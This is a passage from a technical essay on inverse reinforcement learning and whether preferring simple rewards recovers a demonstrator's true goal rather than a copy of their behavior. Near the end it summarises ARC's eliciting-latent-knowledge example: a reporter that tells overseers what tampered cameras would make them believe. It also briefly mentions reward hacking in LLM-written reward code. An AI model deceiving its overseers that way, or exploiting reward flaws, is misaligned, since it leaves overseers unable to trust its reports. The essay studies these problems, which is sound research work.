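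Filipović concludes that if the agent's own interests decide which distinctions count, almost any pattern becomes rational, and that anything stricter needs a further theory of what people may reasonably care about. He suggests giving up the finer distinctions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. Robot designers can similarly choose what the reward may depend on for each domain. A reward that depends on the position of the person's arms is probably a copying reward in a kitchen, but in a dance lesson the position of the arms is the goal.

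### Who chooses the features

Most methods let the designer decide what the reward may depend on. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* defends the standard form of reward, provided there is "an appropriate way to describe states of affairs". DeepMind (2021) likewise asks which tasks a reward can capture for a given state space. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories.

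Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment shows roughly how much information the choice of features can supply. They ran their algorithm once with a feature for each of the 64 blocks and once with features only for the blocks that had a nonzero reward. Each block had a 10 percent chance of having a nonzero reward, so identifying the right blocks takes about 30 bits on average. In the second version, the designer supplied those bits, and the algorithm had to learn only the weights. Going from 64 features to 6 also reduces the number of demonstrations their theorem requires by a factor of about 15, for a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability.

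A short list of features may omit something the true reward includes, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then weakens in proportion to the largest omitted amount in any state. A list can also exclude copying and still miss the goal, as in the newspaper carrier example. If the only feature is whether the car is in town, the learner can no longer return "turn right". It can return a reward for staying in town, but not one based on the subscribers' houses. A designer who adds features marking those houses has already identified the goal the learner was meant to find.

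The designer has less control over what the reward may depend on when the learner constructs its own state. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, propose treating the construction of the state as a non-trivial part of intelligent behavior. A robot that learns a state from camera images to predict the next image has to retain the posture and speed of the person's arm, because both affect what it will see. A reward for copying the person needs the same variables.

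## Measuring a reward's length relative to a world model

A designer who doesn't want to restrict what a reward may depend on can instead have the learner measure a reward's length relative to its world model. A household robot needs a model of the kitchen to do anything useful there. That model already separates dishes from other objects and predicts what happens when a dish goes into the dishwasher. The intended reward in the kitchen example took 36 bits, and a program that starts from nothing would use many of them to define a dish and a dishwasher. A learner that already has these concepts only needs to specify which ones the reward uses.

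### A short pointer to the goal

The conditional complexity K(R | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the reward R when given the world model W. As in the earlier bound on the copying reward, the program can use W without adding W's length to its own. Every candidate reward uses the same W, so the length of W, which may be enormous, does not affect the comparison.

Measuring a reward's length relative to W also gives the learner a reason to prefer one description language over another. Before comparing any rewards, the learner adopted the concepts in W because they helped it predict the world, so nobody chose them to make a favored reward short.

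Suppose that W tracks 64 kinds of event in the kitchen, one of which is a dish reaching the dishwasher. Specifying that event takes 6 bits, and specifying that each occurrence earns a point takes 4 more, so the intended reward takes 10 bits. After k rounds its total is 10 + 4k, compared with 1 + 16k for the constant reward and 64 for the copying table. The intended reward is now the shortest from the first round, when it takes 14 bits against 17 for the constant reward, through the thirteenth, when it takes 62. At the fourteenth it takes 66, and the table is again the shortest. Recording the person's habit of crossing the room first still takes 4 bits a round, so the 26 bits saved on the goal delay this change by only six or seven rounds.

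The copying reward can use the world model too. Because W predicts where each step leads, a program can reconstruct the route from its starting state (6 bits) and its eight moves (16 bits). If the instruction to replay the route takes another 10 bits, the copying reward is 32 bits long instead of 64 and is the shortest from the sixth round onward.

No world model can give every goal a short description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, and the same limit applies to rewards. At most 1,024 rewards can therefore be described in 10 bits or fewer. If W has a million concepts and treats them all alike, pointing to one takes about 20 bits. The intended reward then takes 24 bits. It is the shortest from the second round to the ninth and ties with the 64-bit table at the tenth.

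The goal's concept also has to be in W. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tests what a language model can work out from behavior when it sees no rewards. The model received only sequences of actions and resulting observations from seven small environments and had to describe the states, actions and objects. In an environment with lava, it recovered the structure correctly in every run, but it called the lava an "unclear entity" and never identified it as a hazard. In a version of Minesweeper, it found in two of three runs that every observation contained exactly four ones and nine zeros. It did not identify the task in any run, and in one run with the real names of the environment's components, it mistook the task for a card-matching game.

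These results are compatible with a short pointer, because a learner that has a concept for lava tiles can state "avoid those" briefly once the demonstrations support it. A distinction that makes no difference to prediction is harder to state briefly. In the newspaper carrier example, if subscribers' houses look and behave like all the others, W has no concept that covers them, so the list of 40 houses still takes about 238 bits.

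### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the instrumental rewards described earlier, has also suggested a way to tell from a policy alone whether an agent has a goal. Her measure compares the length of the goal with the length of the behavior. She has said it might count as a formal version of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and purposes.

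Her setting has a policy π, a utility function U (the discounted sum of rewards, which may depend on the whole history) and a prior ζ, which represents the agent's beliefs about how its environment responds. The simplest definition of goal-directedness, that π is optimal for some U and some ζ, would include every policy, because U can be a copying reward or ζ can represent the belief that any departure from π leads to disaster.

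The natural repair is to require U and ζ to be short. Description length is only defined up to a constant, however, so a fixed limit on the number of bits would be arbitrary. Kosoy therefore considers requiring the policy to be much longer than U and ζ together, so that describing the agent by its goal saves a lot of space. With description length alone, no computable optimal policy can meet this requirement. The phrase "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, so

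K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c

where c is the length of a general instruction to optimize. A chess program that plays perfectly is hardly longer, by this measure, than the rules of chess plus the instruction to search for the best move.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well. She imagines a program that outputs a circuit, which then chooses the actions. The complexity C is a weighted sum of five terms: the length of the program, the size of the circuit, the memory the circuit needs, and the time and memory the program needs to produce the circuit. She compares producing the circuit to training a neural network, and running it to using the trained network. Time enters as a logarithm, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing out n bits. Finding a good chess move takes far more computation than checking for checkmate, so C(π) can now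 be much larger than C(U).

The measure itself is a number g. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ for which every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

Here ζ₀ is a default prior that gives each environment a weight of 2^(−C). The Kullback–Leibler term lowers the score as ζ departs from that default, so an agent can't get a high score from unusual beliefs that make its behavior look sensible. Suppose that U takes 36 bits to describe, that the Kullback–Leibler term is 100 bits, and that the simplest policy that does as well as π has a complexity of 500 bits. Then this choice of U and ζ shows that g is at least 500 − 36 − 100 = 364 bits.

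A copying reward can't produce a score like that. The condition has to hold for every policy that does as well as π, including π itself, so

g ≤ C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ)

A copying reward contains the policy, so C(U) is about equal to C(π). Since the divergence is never negative, the bound is close to zero or below it. Constant rewards fail because every policy does equally well under them, including one that always takes the same action, so g can't exceed the few bits that such a policy needs.

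Kosoy later corrected her claim that the definition needs to account for computing resources. In the unbounded version, ordinary Kolmogorov complexity K replaces C, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which weights every computable environment by the length of its program. The troublesome inequality no longer applies, because the mixture of all these environments is uncomputable and no program can optimize under it. One advantage of this version is that switching to a different general-purpose programming language changes g by at most a constant. But a perfectly goal-directed policy, with infinite g, has to be uncomputable, so no actual robot or person could have one.

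One commenter on the proposal objected that a small wrapper turns any policy into a reward function that checks whether the agent followed it. Any trick that shortens the reward would also shorten the policy through the same wrapper, so C(π) could never be much larger than C(U). Kosoy agreed that this is true of the contrived reward and said that is why the framework rejects it. A policy has a high g only if some other utility function justifies it with C(U) much lower than C(π). She is right about the definition, which requires only one good pair of U and ζ, so adding a copying reward to the candidates can't lower another reward's score.

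A learner has to act on the pair it finds, so it isn't enough for a good pair to exist. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. In her formal version, for any pair (U, ζ) and tolerated loss ε, there is a level of g such that if a policy reaches it for both (U, ζ) and a second pair, a policy that is optimal for the second pair loses at most ε as judged by the first. She called the conjecture especially important and contrasted it with Armstrong's thesis that nobody can deduce preferences from behavior alone. A commenter replied that two different utility functions could still share an optimal policy. Kosoy answered that she wanted to produce behavior that serves the unknown utility, which doesn't always require identifying it. For example, a learner might watch a demonstrator with limited computing power and then pursue the same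 goal with more. She added that she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

Even if such a version exists, it would apply to agents whose behavior is very hard to produce by simpler means. The newspaper carrier's goal is much longer than the carrier's policy, so the right side of the bound is negative. The person in the kitchen also has a goal, but walking between two fixed squares takes little intelligence.

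*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a different measure of goal-directedness, which it illustrates with a mouse that moves toward cheese. The researcher names a decision (the mouse's movement) and a target (whether the mouse gets the cheese), then models how the mouse would act if it were optimizing a utility that depends on the target. The score reflects how well this model predicts the mouse's actual movements. Naming the target in advance rules out a utility for the movements themselves, much as a designer's choice of features does.

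### The telos margin

Under Kosoy's measure, a goal counts only if nothing simple achieves it. The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* also compares a goal with a behavior, but it counts the bits needed to specify that particular behavior given the goal. It starts from the saying that humans are "adaptation executors", not utility maximizers. According to the post, there is always a utility function that rewards adherence to a person's adaptations, so the difference must lie in which description is shorter.

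The behavior complexity is the length of the shortest program that maps the agent's history to its next action. The utility complexity has two parts. One is the length of a utility function for which the behavior is optimal, given Solomonoff's expectations about the environment. The other, which the post calls specification complexity, is the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behavior from all the behaviors that are optimal for that utility function. If P is the probability of the agent's behavior among the optimal ones, with simpler behaviors more probable, this second part is −log₂ P. The telos margin is then

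(behavior complexity + C) − (length of the utility function + specification complexity)

where C is now the fixed cost of turning a behavior into a utility function that rewards it.

The zero utility function shows why the second part is necessary. It does not narrow down which behavior the agent has, so its specification complexity is nearly the agent's whole behavior complexity, which cancels the saving from its short length. A utility function that copies the behavior needs no further specification, but its own length includes the behavior. The post uses its total length as the baseline, so its margin is zero.

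The post's example of a high margin is an AI that maximizes paperclips. Its behavior would be very complicated because it has to respond to every obstacle, but a short program can check for paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no margin, because describing its supposed goal of giving the right answer takes as many bits as describing what it does. The post places humans in between. One commenter objected that some agents have no utility function, such as one that always moves from A to B to C and back to A. The reply was that a utility function over the full history can reward each of these moves. This is the same disagreement as in the two-state world, where the only state-only reward that fit a person who always moves was a constant one.

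In the kitchen, suppose every table of 64 moves is equally likely. A constant reward then takes 129 bits, 1 for the reward and 128 to specify the moves, while a full copying table takes 128. Under the intended reward, at most two directions are equally good in any ordinary state, so specifying the move takes at most 1 bit. Two states are unusual, those where the person stands at the table with empty hands or at the dishwasher with full ones, and we allow 2 bits for each. The moves then take at most 66 bits and the reward itself takes 36, for a total of at most 102, so the intended reward gives the shortest description of the three even without a world model.

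Under this rule, the learner encodes a habit only once, because it specifies a whole policy instead of recording each step. More repetitions therefore never favor copying. But the learner has to know what the person would do in all 64 states, and the demonstrations show only eight. If the learner counts only those eight, the totals are 17 bits for the constant reward, 40 for the intended reward and 64 for the copying table, so it chooses the constant reward. If the intended reward is 10 bits long, its total falls to 14 bits, the lowest of the three, no matter how many rounds the learner watches.

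### The pointer to the demonstrator

Short pointers cause a problem because a good world model includes people as well as dishes. A robot that shares a kitchen with someone has to predict where that person will step next, if only to avoid a collision. If it can predict them well, then "what this person does" is also a short description, so a copying reward, which rewards the robot for doing the same, is short too.

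Suppose the pointer to the person takes 5 bits and the robot's model of the person predicts every step. Nothing else needs to be recorded, so the total is 5 bits after any number of rounds. The table compares this total with those of the other candidates.

| Reward | Bits to state | Total, round 1 | Total, round 6 | Total, round 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 17 | 97 | 225 |
| Intended, as a pointer | 10 | 14 | 34 | 66 |
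| Copying table | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Copying by replaying the route | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| "What this person does" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pointer to the person gives the shortest total description from the first round, and the model of the person can be imperfect. If the model leaves 4 bits per round unexplained, as the intended reward does, the pointer stays 5 bits shorter however many rounds there are. If the model has no earlier data on this person's habit but learns it after one round, the pointer would need about 9 bits in total. The intended reward becomes shorter only if the model predicts the person worse than the goal and the planner do. With 5 unexplained bits per round, for example, the two tie at the fifth round and the intended reward is shorter from the sixth.

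A model of the person may also represent what the person wants. A reward defined as "what this person is trying to achieve" could then be as short as one defined as "what this person does", but the habit would still have to be recorded separately.

A designer might try to remove the person from the world model before measuring lengths. In the formal setting the demonstrator is already outside the world model, but in a shared kitchen the transition probabilities also describe the person's movements. Removing the person could make the intended reward longer, since a goal such as "each mug is where she keeps it" refers to her. By the earlier bound, if the learner knows the demonstrator's planner, a world model that shortens the goal to 10 bits also limits the shortest copying reward to 10 bits plus a constant.

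As proposed, neither Kosoy's measure nor the telos margin lets a utility function use concepts from a world model to shorten its description. Kosoy's measure counts the length of U separately from ζ, so the descriptions of both "clean mug" and "what this person does" must include their concepts in full. If a designer made both measures conditional on a world model that contains the demonstrator, the demonstrator's policy would itself take about 5 bits to describe. Describing a goal can't save more bits than the length of the behavior, apart from a constant, so no goal of that person could score high.

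The Alignment Research Center described a similar problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras in the vault will show. The designers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. One possible reporter is a direct translator, which reads the answer from the AI's own representation of the diamond. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the right answers in training. Their answers differ if a thief tampers with the cameras, because the human simulator reports what a person would believe from the altered footage.

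A preference for simple reporters doesn't reliably select the translator. The AI may represent the diamond in terms quite unlike human concepts, which would make the translator long, while a model of human judgment may already be available. The copying reward in the kitchen is short for the same reason. People produced the training data in both cases, so a pointer to those people is a short description of the data.

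### Reward code written by language models

A language model can serve as a practical description language with concepts already in it. Any prior over programs defines a description language. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) uses the standard conversion, in which a program with probability p gets a code of −log₂ p bits, rounded up. If a language model writes a particular reward program once in a thousand attempts, that program's code is about 10 bits long, regardless of how many lines the program has.

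A language model assigns a probability to every string, and prompting it with examples turns this into a distribution over programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses such a distribution as its prior. The method can't compute the exact posterior over infinitely many programs, so it samples a set of them from the model and weights them. This makes the search practical, but the learner can't return a reward that was never sampled, even if that reward is short.

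Most systems of this kind start from a written task description. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward code generation as compiling verbal descriptions into executable reward functions, though it also mentions work that generates rewards from video demonstrations.

In *PROF*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a written objective and the definitions of the observations and actions, and ask it for reward functions in Python. They then use a single expert trajectory to rank the candidates without training an agent. Each candidate's score is the average of two fractions, the share of trajectories in a large dataset that the expert outscores and the share of 10,000 noisy versions of its own trajectory that it outscores. To allow for other good trajectories in the data, they raise the expert's total by 1 percent before comparing. GPT-4o then compares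 the best and worst candidates, explains the difference and rewrites the code.

This ranking is a kind of margin, and both unwanted rewards can get a perfect score on it. Under a reward of 1 per step, the noisy versions have the same total as the expert because they are the same length, so they fall below the raised threshold. So does every trajectory in the dataset that isn't more than 1 percent longer. A reward given only for the expert's exact observations and actions also gets a perfect score, since the noisy versions don't match them. The ranking therefore doesn't exclude these rewards, but GPT-4o is given the objective, so it is unlikely to propose a constant or a list of recorded actions as a reward for running.

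On nine datasets of simulated running robots, agents trained with PROF's rewards scored 724.8 in total, compared with 692.4 for the true rewards and 713.3 for the best method that rewards similarity to the expert. PROF also had the highest total on six maze datasets, with 409.4 against 378.0 for the true rewards. On one dataset for a hopping robot, it did worse than the similarity method, 65.9 against 80.9, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the successful trajectories. Results were best after one round of rewriting the rewards for running and two for mazes. Sun and colleagues warn that more rounds risk reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in the reward. Since PROF beat the true rewards, the scores measure how useful its rewards are for training and don't show that it recovered the true ones.

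*GRACE* is closer to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because its language model gets no description of the task. The model writes reward programs that should score states from expert trajectories higher than states from random ones, and the evolutionary search shows it examples that a program got wrong. The search has no explicit penalty for length, so any preference for simple rewards comes from the programs the model tends to write.

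Several design choices make constant and behavior-copying rewards unlikely here. A constant can't separate expert states from random ones. The program receives only the state, so it can't reward an action directly. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an episode ends on success, the system counts only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. This leaves out the route and keeps mostly the result, which strongly hints at where to find the goal.

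With those hints, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for perfect accuracy on held-out trajectories across 20 BabyAI tasks. A list of memorized states would probably have failed this test, because the layouts vary. Agents trained on the rewards then reached a red ball among distractors every time, compared with 35 percent for GAIL, an imitation method that had 2,000 expert trajectories. On a new task that required opening a matching door, they succeeded 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for agents trained on the true reward. A language model's concepts help most when the state is already described in terms the model can name. On a simulated humanoid, the rewards led to lower scores than GAIL's, and *GRACE* suggests that the language model may struggle to reason over long arrays of numbers.

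*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) adds an explicit test of whether the demonstrator's behavior makes sense. A vision-language model proposes Python programs after one to three demonstrations. Each program turns a scene into goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, such as placing utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planner then scores each program under a fixed Boltzmann model with one level for the choice of strategy and another for the movements. A detour counts as evidence for a subgoal only if a more direct plan would have been better without that subgoal.

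Their score also penalizes programs that are too loose. If someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout, "put the mug on the coaster" fits the demonstration. But few of the low-effort ways to do that also keep the mug upright, so under this program the upright movement would be a surprising coincidence. The system estimates the fraction of movements that still qualify after each added requirement, and gives the more specific program more credit when that fraction is smaller. A program that accepts any behavior would get no such credit, which resembles the specification cost in the telos margin. The score can also include a prior that favors short programs.

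In a simulated world of 2D objects, the full system succeeded in 59 percent of new scenes after three demonstrations of spatial tasks, compared with 22 percent without the planner's score. On a real robot arm with four long tasks, the full system inferred the right program for three of the four, while the versions without the score inferred none. Success in new scenes after three demonstrations fell from 57 percent to 10 percent when Zandonati and colleagues removed the score. The version without the score did better when they withheld the detailed reconstruction of the scene. They think the model had been fitting its programs to that particular scene. So a language model with plenty of human concepts can still write something close to a record of the demonstration, and in these tests the scoring prevented it.

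*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model's concepts without having it write code. The model infers a high-level intent by comparing preferred and non-preferred behavior. The system then matches each new state to a training state that is equivalent given that intent, and reuses the learned reward. In four simulated tabletop tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching states by appearance or by general similarity of meaning.

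Language models can also write short descriptions of behavior that leave out the goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) gives a language model a description of an agent's path and asks it to write many short, fast Python programs that could have produced that path. The model must treat the behavior as the output of a simple program, even if the agent was following a sophisticated plan. Adding one line of code to such a program would turn it into a behavior-copying reward.

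## Whether the intended reward could still be the shortest

By the bound derived earlier, the shortest copying reward is at most c bits longer than the intended reward, where c is the length of the wrapper. The bound allows either to be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that for humans the copying reward is shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that their arguments don't establish this.

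### The case that human goals are long

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner-reward pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. They don't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the problem. Their argument is mostly qualitative.

In an experiment on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable account of a shopper has to specify how strong the effect is for each product. More generally, every pair determines the person's regret in each state, the value of acting optimally minus the value of what the person does. This function is complicated for a real person but trivial for the degenerate pairs. The indifferent and greedy pairs have no regret anywhere, and the anti-greedy pair has the same regret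 at every step.

Human biases take a long description, but so does a human policy, so length alone doesn't establish their conclusion. They therefore argue that the biases contain information the policy lacks. Two observers who know everything a person does can still disagree about which actions were mistakes. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions also affects what people report about their own values. A decomposition into planner and reward would thus include facts about whoever made it.

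Their last argument is that philosophers have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to extract preferences from behavior. Economists infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally, but someone who fails at an achievable task did not necessarily want to fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair is not close to the shortest pair compatible with the policy (Conjecture 9). The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest (Proposition 7), so if the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favors them over the reasonable pair.

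### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo accepts Proposition 7 but disputes the conjecture. He first applies the same reasoning to physics, where laws and initial conditions explain the events of the universe much as a planner and a reward explain a policy. Degenerate pairs exist here too. The universe could begin as an empty void, with a law that lists everything that then happens, or the initial conditions could be the complete list of events, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest pair, because the list can be generated in the shortest available way. The true laws are complicated and physicists have not finished finding them. Unlike the list of events, they also determine what would have happened in other circumstances. By Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, simplicity could not identify the laws of physics either, and Kokotajlo expects most philosophers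 of science to reject that argument.

He then points out that every way of generating a policy, including the shortest, contains information that the policy doesn't. An account can therefore contain more information than the policy without its program being longer than the policy's shortest program.

This leaves open what Kokotajlo calls the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. If it is true, the shortest way to write the policy is to run the intended planner on the intended reward. A degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so the copying reward contains the intended reward, and the wrapper makes it longer. This is consistent with Proposition 7.

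Kokotajlo doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true. He suspects that simplicity is insufficient for other reasons, one being that a mature theory of the brain may not divide it into a planner and a reward. But he gives an example in which the simplest explanation seems to identify the right motive. Someone gives little to the poor, gives conspicuously, and gives to ineffective charities. The explanation that they want to look generous is shorter than the explanation that they care about the poor, because the latter needs a separate excuse for each of these facts.

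### Near-copies and theory of mind

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that prediction doesn't require a decomposition in physics or psychology. He said a decomposition matters for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would happen if something were different. He expects physics to work by simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial state, but would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behavior. He also argued that if N decompositions have about the same complexity as the correct one, the correct one has about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo answered that many of these candidates are the correct theory with a twist added, so a search in order of length reaches the correct theory before those versions.

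Armstrong was again less concerned with the three named pairs, which two bits of extra information would exclude, than with the many others that would remain. His paper with Mindermann describes one such pair, which divides the states into two sets by some simple rule, then uses the indifferent planner with a zero reward in one set and the greedy planner with the copying reward in the other. Some critics had suggested requiring the planner and the reward to have comparable complexity, but hybrids like this can divide the complexity between the two in any proportion. Armstrong thinks that by the time a designer has excluded all such near-copies, they will have defined the right pair by hand.

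He also explained that the right pair seems simple because people have an innate theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. That ability is very hard to write as a program, as are other skills that people use without effort.

The disagreement narrowed when Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture of the policy and a blank page, and the other into the same picture and an intricate picture of the biases. The second file must be larger if the picture of the biases is at least partly independent of the picture of the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because under his hypothesis the biases are not independent of the policy. Armstrong agreed that a short program might compute the biases from the policy, but he counted nobody having found one as evidence against it. Kokotajlo's point about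 physics limits the strength of this evidence, since people don't find physical laws by trying programs in order of length either.

### With the rationality model fixed

A learner with a fixed rationality model doesn't need to describe anyone's biases, because the regret in each state follows from the reward and the known planner. This makes the argument from biases much weaker. Fixing the model also rules out the negated reward and the hybrid that uses an indifferent planner. The excuses in the charity example are part of the planner too, so a learner that assumes a rational donor could not add them and would have to explain the giving with a motive that fits it.

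Kokotajlo's comparison with physics also becomes weaker. If the laws are already known, a physicist can't use a complete list of events as the initial conditions, because the real laws would not turn the list into those events. But a known planner does turn the copying reward into the observed behavior.

What remains is whether the behavior determines the goal. The exchange didn't put it this way, but the chain rule, a standard identity for Kolmogorov complexity, gives the difference in length. With every length measured relative to the planner and the world model,

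K(R*) ≈ K(copying reward) + K(R* | copying reward)

The rule applies because a short program computes the copying reward from the intended reward R*. The last term is the number of bits needed to state the goal to someone who already knows the complete behavior. The approximation ignores terms that grow with the logarithm of the lengths. These terms are negligible for a long goal but can matter for a goal of a few dozen bits.

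In the dinner table example, the last term is small because the short instruction "reward the states in which the person stops carrying" recovers the goal. For the newspaper carrier, it is about 238 bits, the length of the subscriber list. In their argument about contingent judgments, Armstrong and Mindermann claim that the corresponding term for pairs is large for humans. Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires that term to be close to zero.

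Even if it is close to zero, the preference for the intended reward is weak: a factor of at most 2^c under the matching prior, or 1,024 for a wrapper of 10 bits. Three things can cancel it:

- **A habit.** In the kitchen example, let the copying program plan from the 36-bit intended reward, add the 10-bit wrapper, and use 8 more bits to break ties by crossing the room first. It takes 54 bits and predicts every step, while the intended reward takes 36 + 4k bits after k rounds. The copying reward is shorter from the fifth round. If the designer lets the reward include the habit as a small bonus, also for 8 bits, the amended goal takes 44 bits and stays ahead by the length of the wrapper.
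- **Many near-copies.** For a noisily rational demonstrator, the theorem of Cao and colleagues allows rewards that agree with the goal's values in some states and copy behavior in the rest. A thousand such hybrids, each 10 bits longer than the intended reward, have about the same total prior as the intended reward. It can be the most probable single reward and still have less than half of the probability.
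- **The choice of language.** A language with a built-in instruction for "reward whatever this planner would do" makes the wrapper nearly free. Two reasonable languages can easily differ by 10 bits.

### Goals against mechanical reactions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system by its goal with describing it by its behavior, a distinction that builds on Dennett's intentional stance. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a wish to reach the ground, and the wish would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal take about equally long to state. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to describe by its goal, because the network that chooses its moves is a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short.

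Their method starts with even odds that a system is a device or an agent, then updates on its recorded actions with Bayes's rule. A device is a table of reactions, and an agent is a goal plus a planner. The test system is a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle responds to its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible tables. As an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it acts optimally except for some rate of errors. The method averages over the possible error rates.

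The table converts their results to bits. Each total includes the bits needed to learn the reactions or identify the goal, so the explanation with the smaller total in each row is better.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest path takes 36) | 121 | 104 |
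| Toward one balloon, then another | 93 | 44 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

For the path from one balloon to another, Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal occasionally. Without goal changes, the agent description takes 133 bits and is longer than the device description. The agent description is 10 bits shorter than the device description for the direct path and 17 bits shorter for the inefficient one, so describing behavior by a goal can be shorter even when the behavior is far from optimal.

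This is evidence about goals such as "reach the blue balloon" against simple reactions. It doesn't test constant or copying rewards, because the four balloons are the only goals considered. A constant utility would make every move optimal, so each step would take 2 bits to encode. Identifying it as a fifth goal would take about 2 more bits. Circling would then take 52 bits, which is shorter than with any balloon as the goal but still twice as long as the table of reactions. The random moves would take 202 bits, making the constant utility their shortest explanation, which would be reasonable for random behavior.

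Copying utilities would cause more trouble in a general version of the method that Orseau and colleagues also describe. This version weights every computable device and every computable utility by 2 to the power of minus its length. They point out that the devices then include an interpreter that can run any agent, so the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the interpreter. A copying utility similarly limits how much longer the agent description can be. The lengths of the two descriptions can therefore differ by at most a constant, so the method can't separate agents from devices by much.

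Their remedy is to count computing time for devices, which penalizes an interpreter that plans. But agents' planning time isn't counted, so almost anything might now look like an agent. They therefore suggest doubling the length of every utility. In the kitchen example, leaving computing time aside, a copying utility of 64 bits would count as 128 and lose to the same table presented as a device, which would still count as 64. The intended reward would count as 72 and also lose, so the person would be classified as a device. With a world model that shortens the goal to 10 bits, the intended reward would count as 20 and win. The correction excludes copying, but it also requires a goal to be less than half as long as the behavior.

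Short behaviors are also a problem for identifying goals by their short descriptions, as Michele Campolo proposed in an essay. Campolo argued that a goal is a short description of behavior across environments of any size, since a table of actions for a maze grows with the maze while "reach the exit" stays the same length. A reader objected that always choosing action A is also a very short policy, but no one would call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because an agent with that policy does nothing to make sure that it can go on choosing A. The newspaper carrier's "turn right" and the triangle's reaction to walls are short in the same way. Growth with maze size also counts only against tables, because a copying reward that runs the planner on the goal doesn't get longer as the maze grows.

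### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The measure that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* illustrates with a mouse and cheese is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It compares a utility's predictions with chance. For a utility U and a policy π, the score is

the average under π of the sum over decisions of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|)]

where π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for U, and β takes whatever value gives the highest score. In the mouse example, the cheese is on the left or the right, and the utility is 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.19. If it always does, the score is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which equals one bit.

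A constant utality always scores zero, because it predicts only random choices. A copying utility gets the maximum score, because any policy with one definite action per state fits its own actions perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* prevents this by measuring goals over variables that exclude the actions, and mentions a penalty on complicated utilities as an alternative. With that penalty, the measure becomes a version of the two-part rule, since the score is the number of bits a reward saves in recording the demonstrations compared with a constant reward. In the kitchen, the intended reward saves 12 bits a round and the copying table saves 16.

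The experiments use a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right, but on 30 percent of its moves the wind pushes it one square farther up. One test enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored optimal agents both by the true reward and by the best utility, based only on the agent's position, that a small neural network could find.

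| Goal squares | Score of the true reward | Score of the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one goal square, the true reward did slightly better, because the network's search can miss the best utility. With more goal squares, the fitted utility did much better, because the agent always headed for the nearest ones and a utility that rewarded only those predicted its path more precisely. In another test, an agent that took random actions 10 percent of the time scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility.

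The fitted network is far longer than the true reward, so these scores don't show that it would be preferred under a length penalty. But "reach the nearest goal squares" predicts better than the true reward and takes about as many bits to describe. Excluding the actions removed the reward that literally copies the behavior, but still left a short reward narrower than the intended one.

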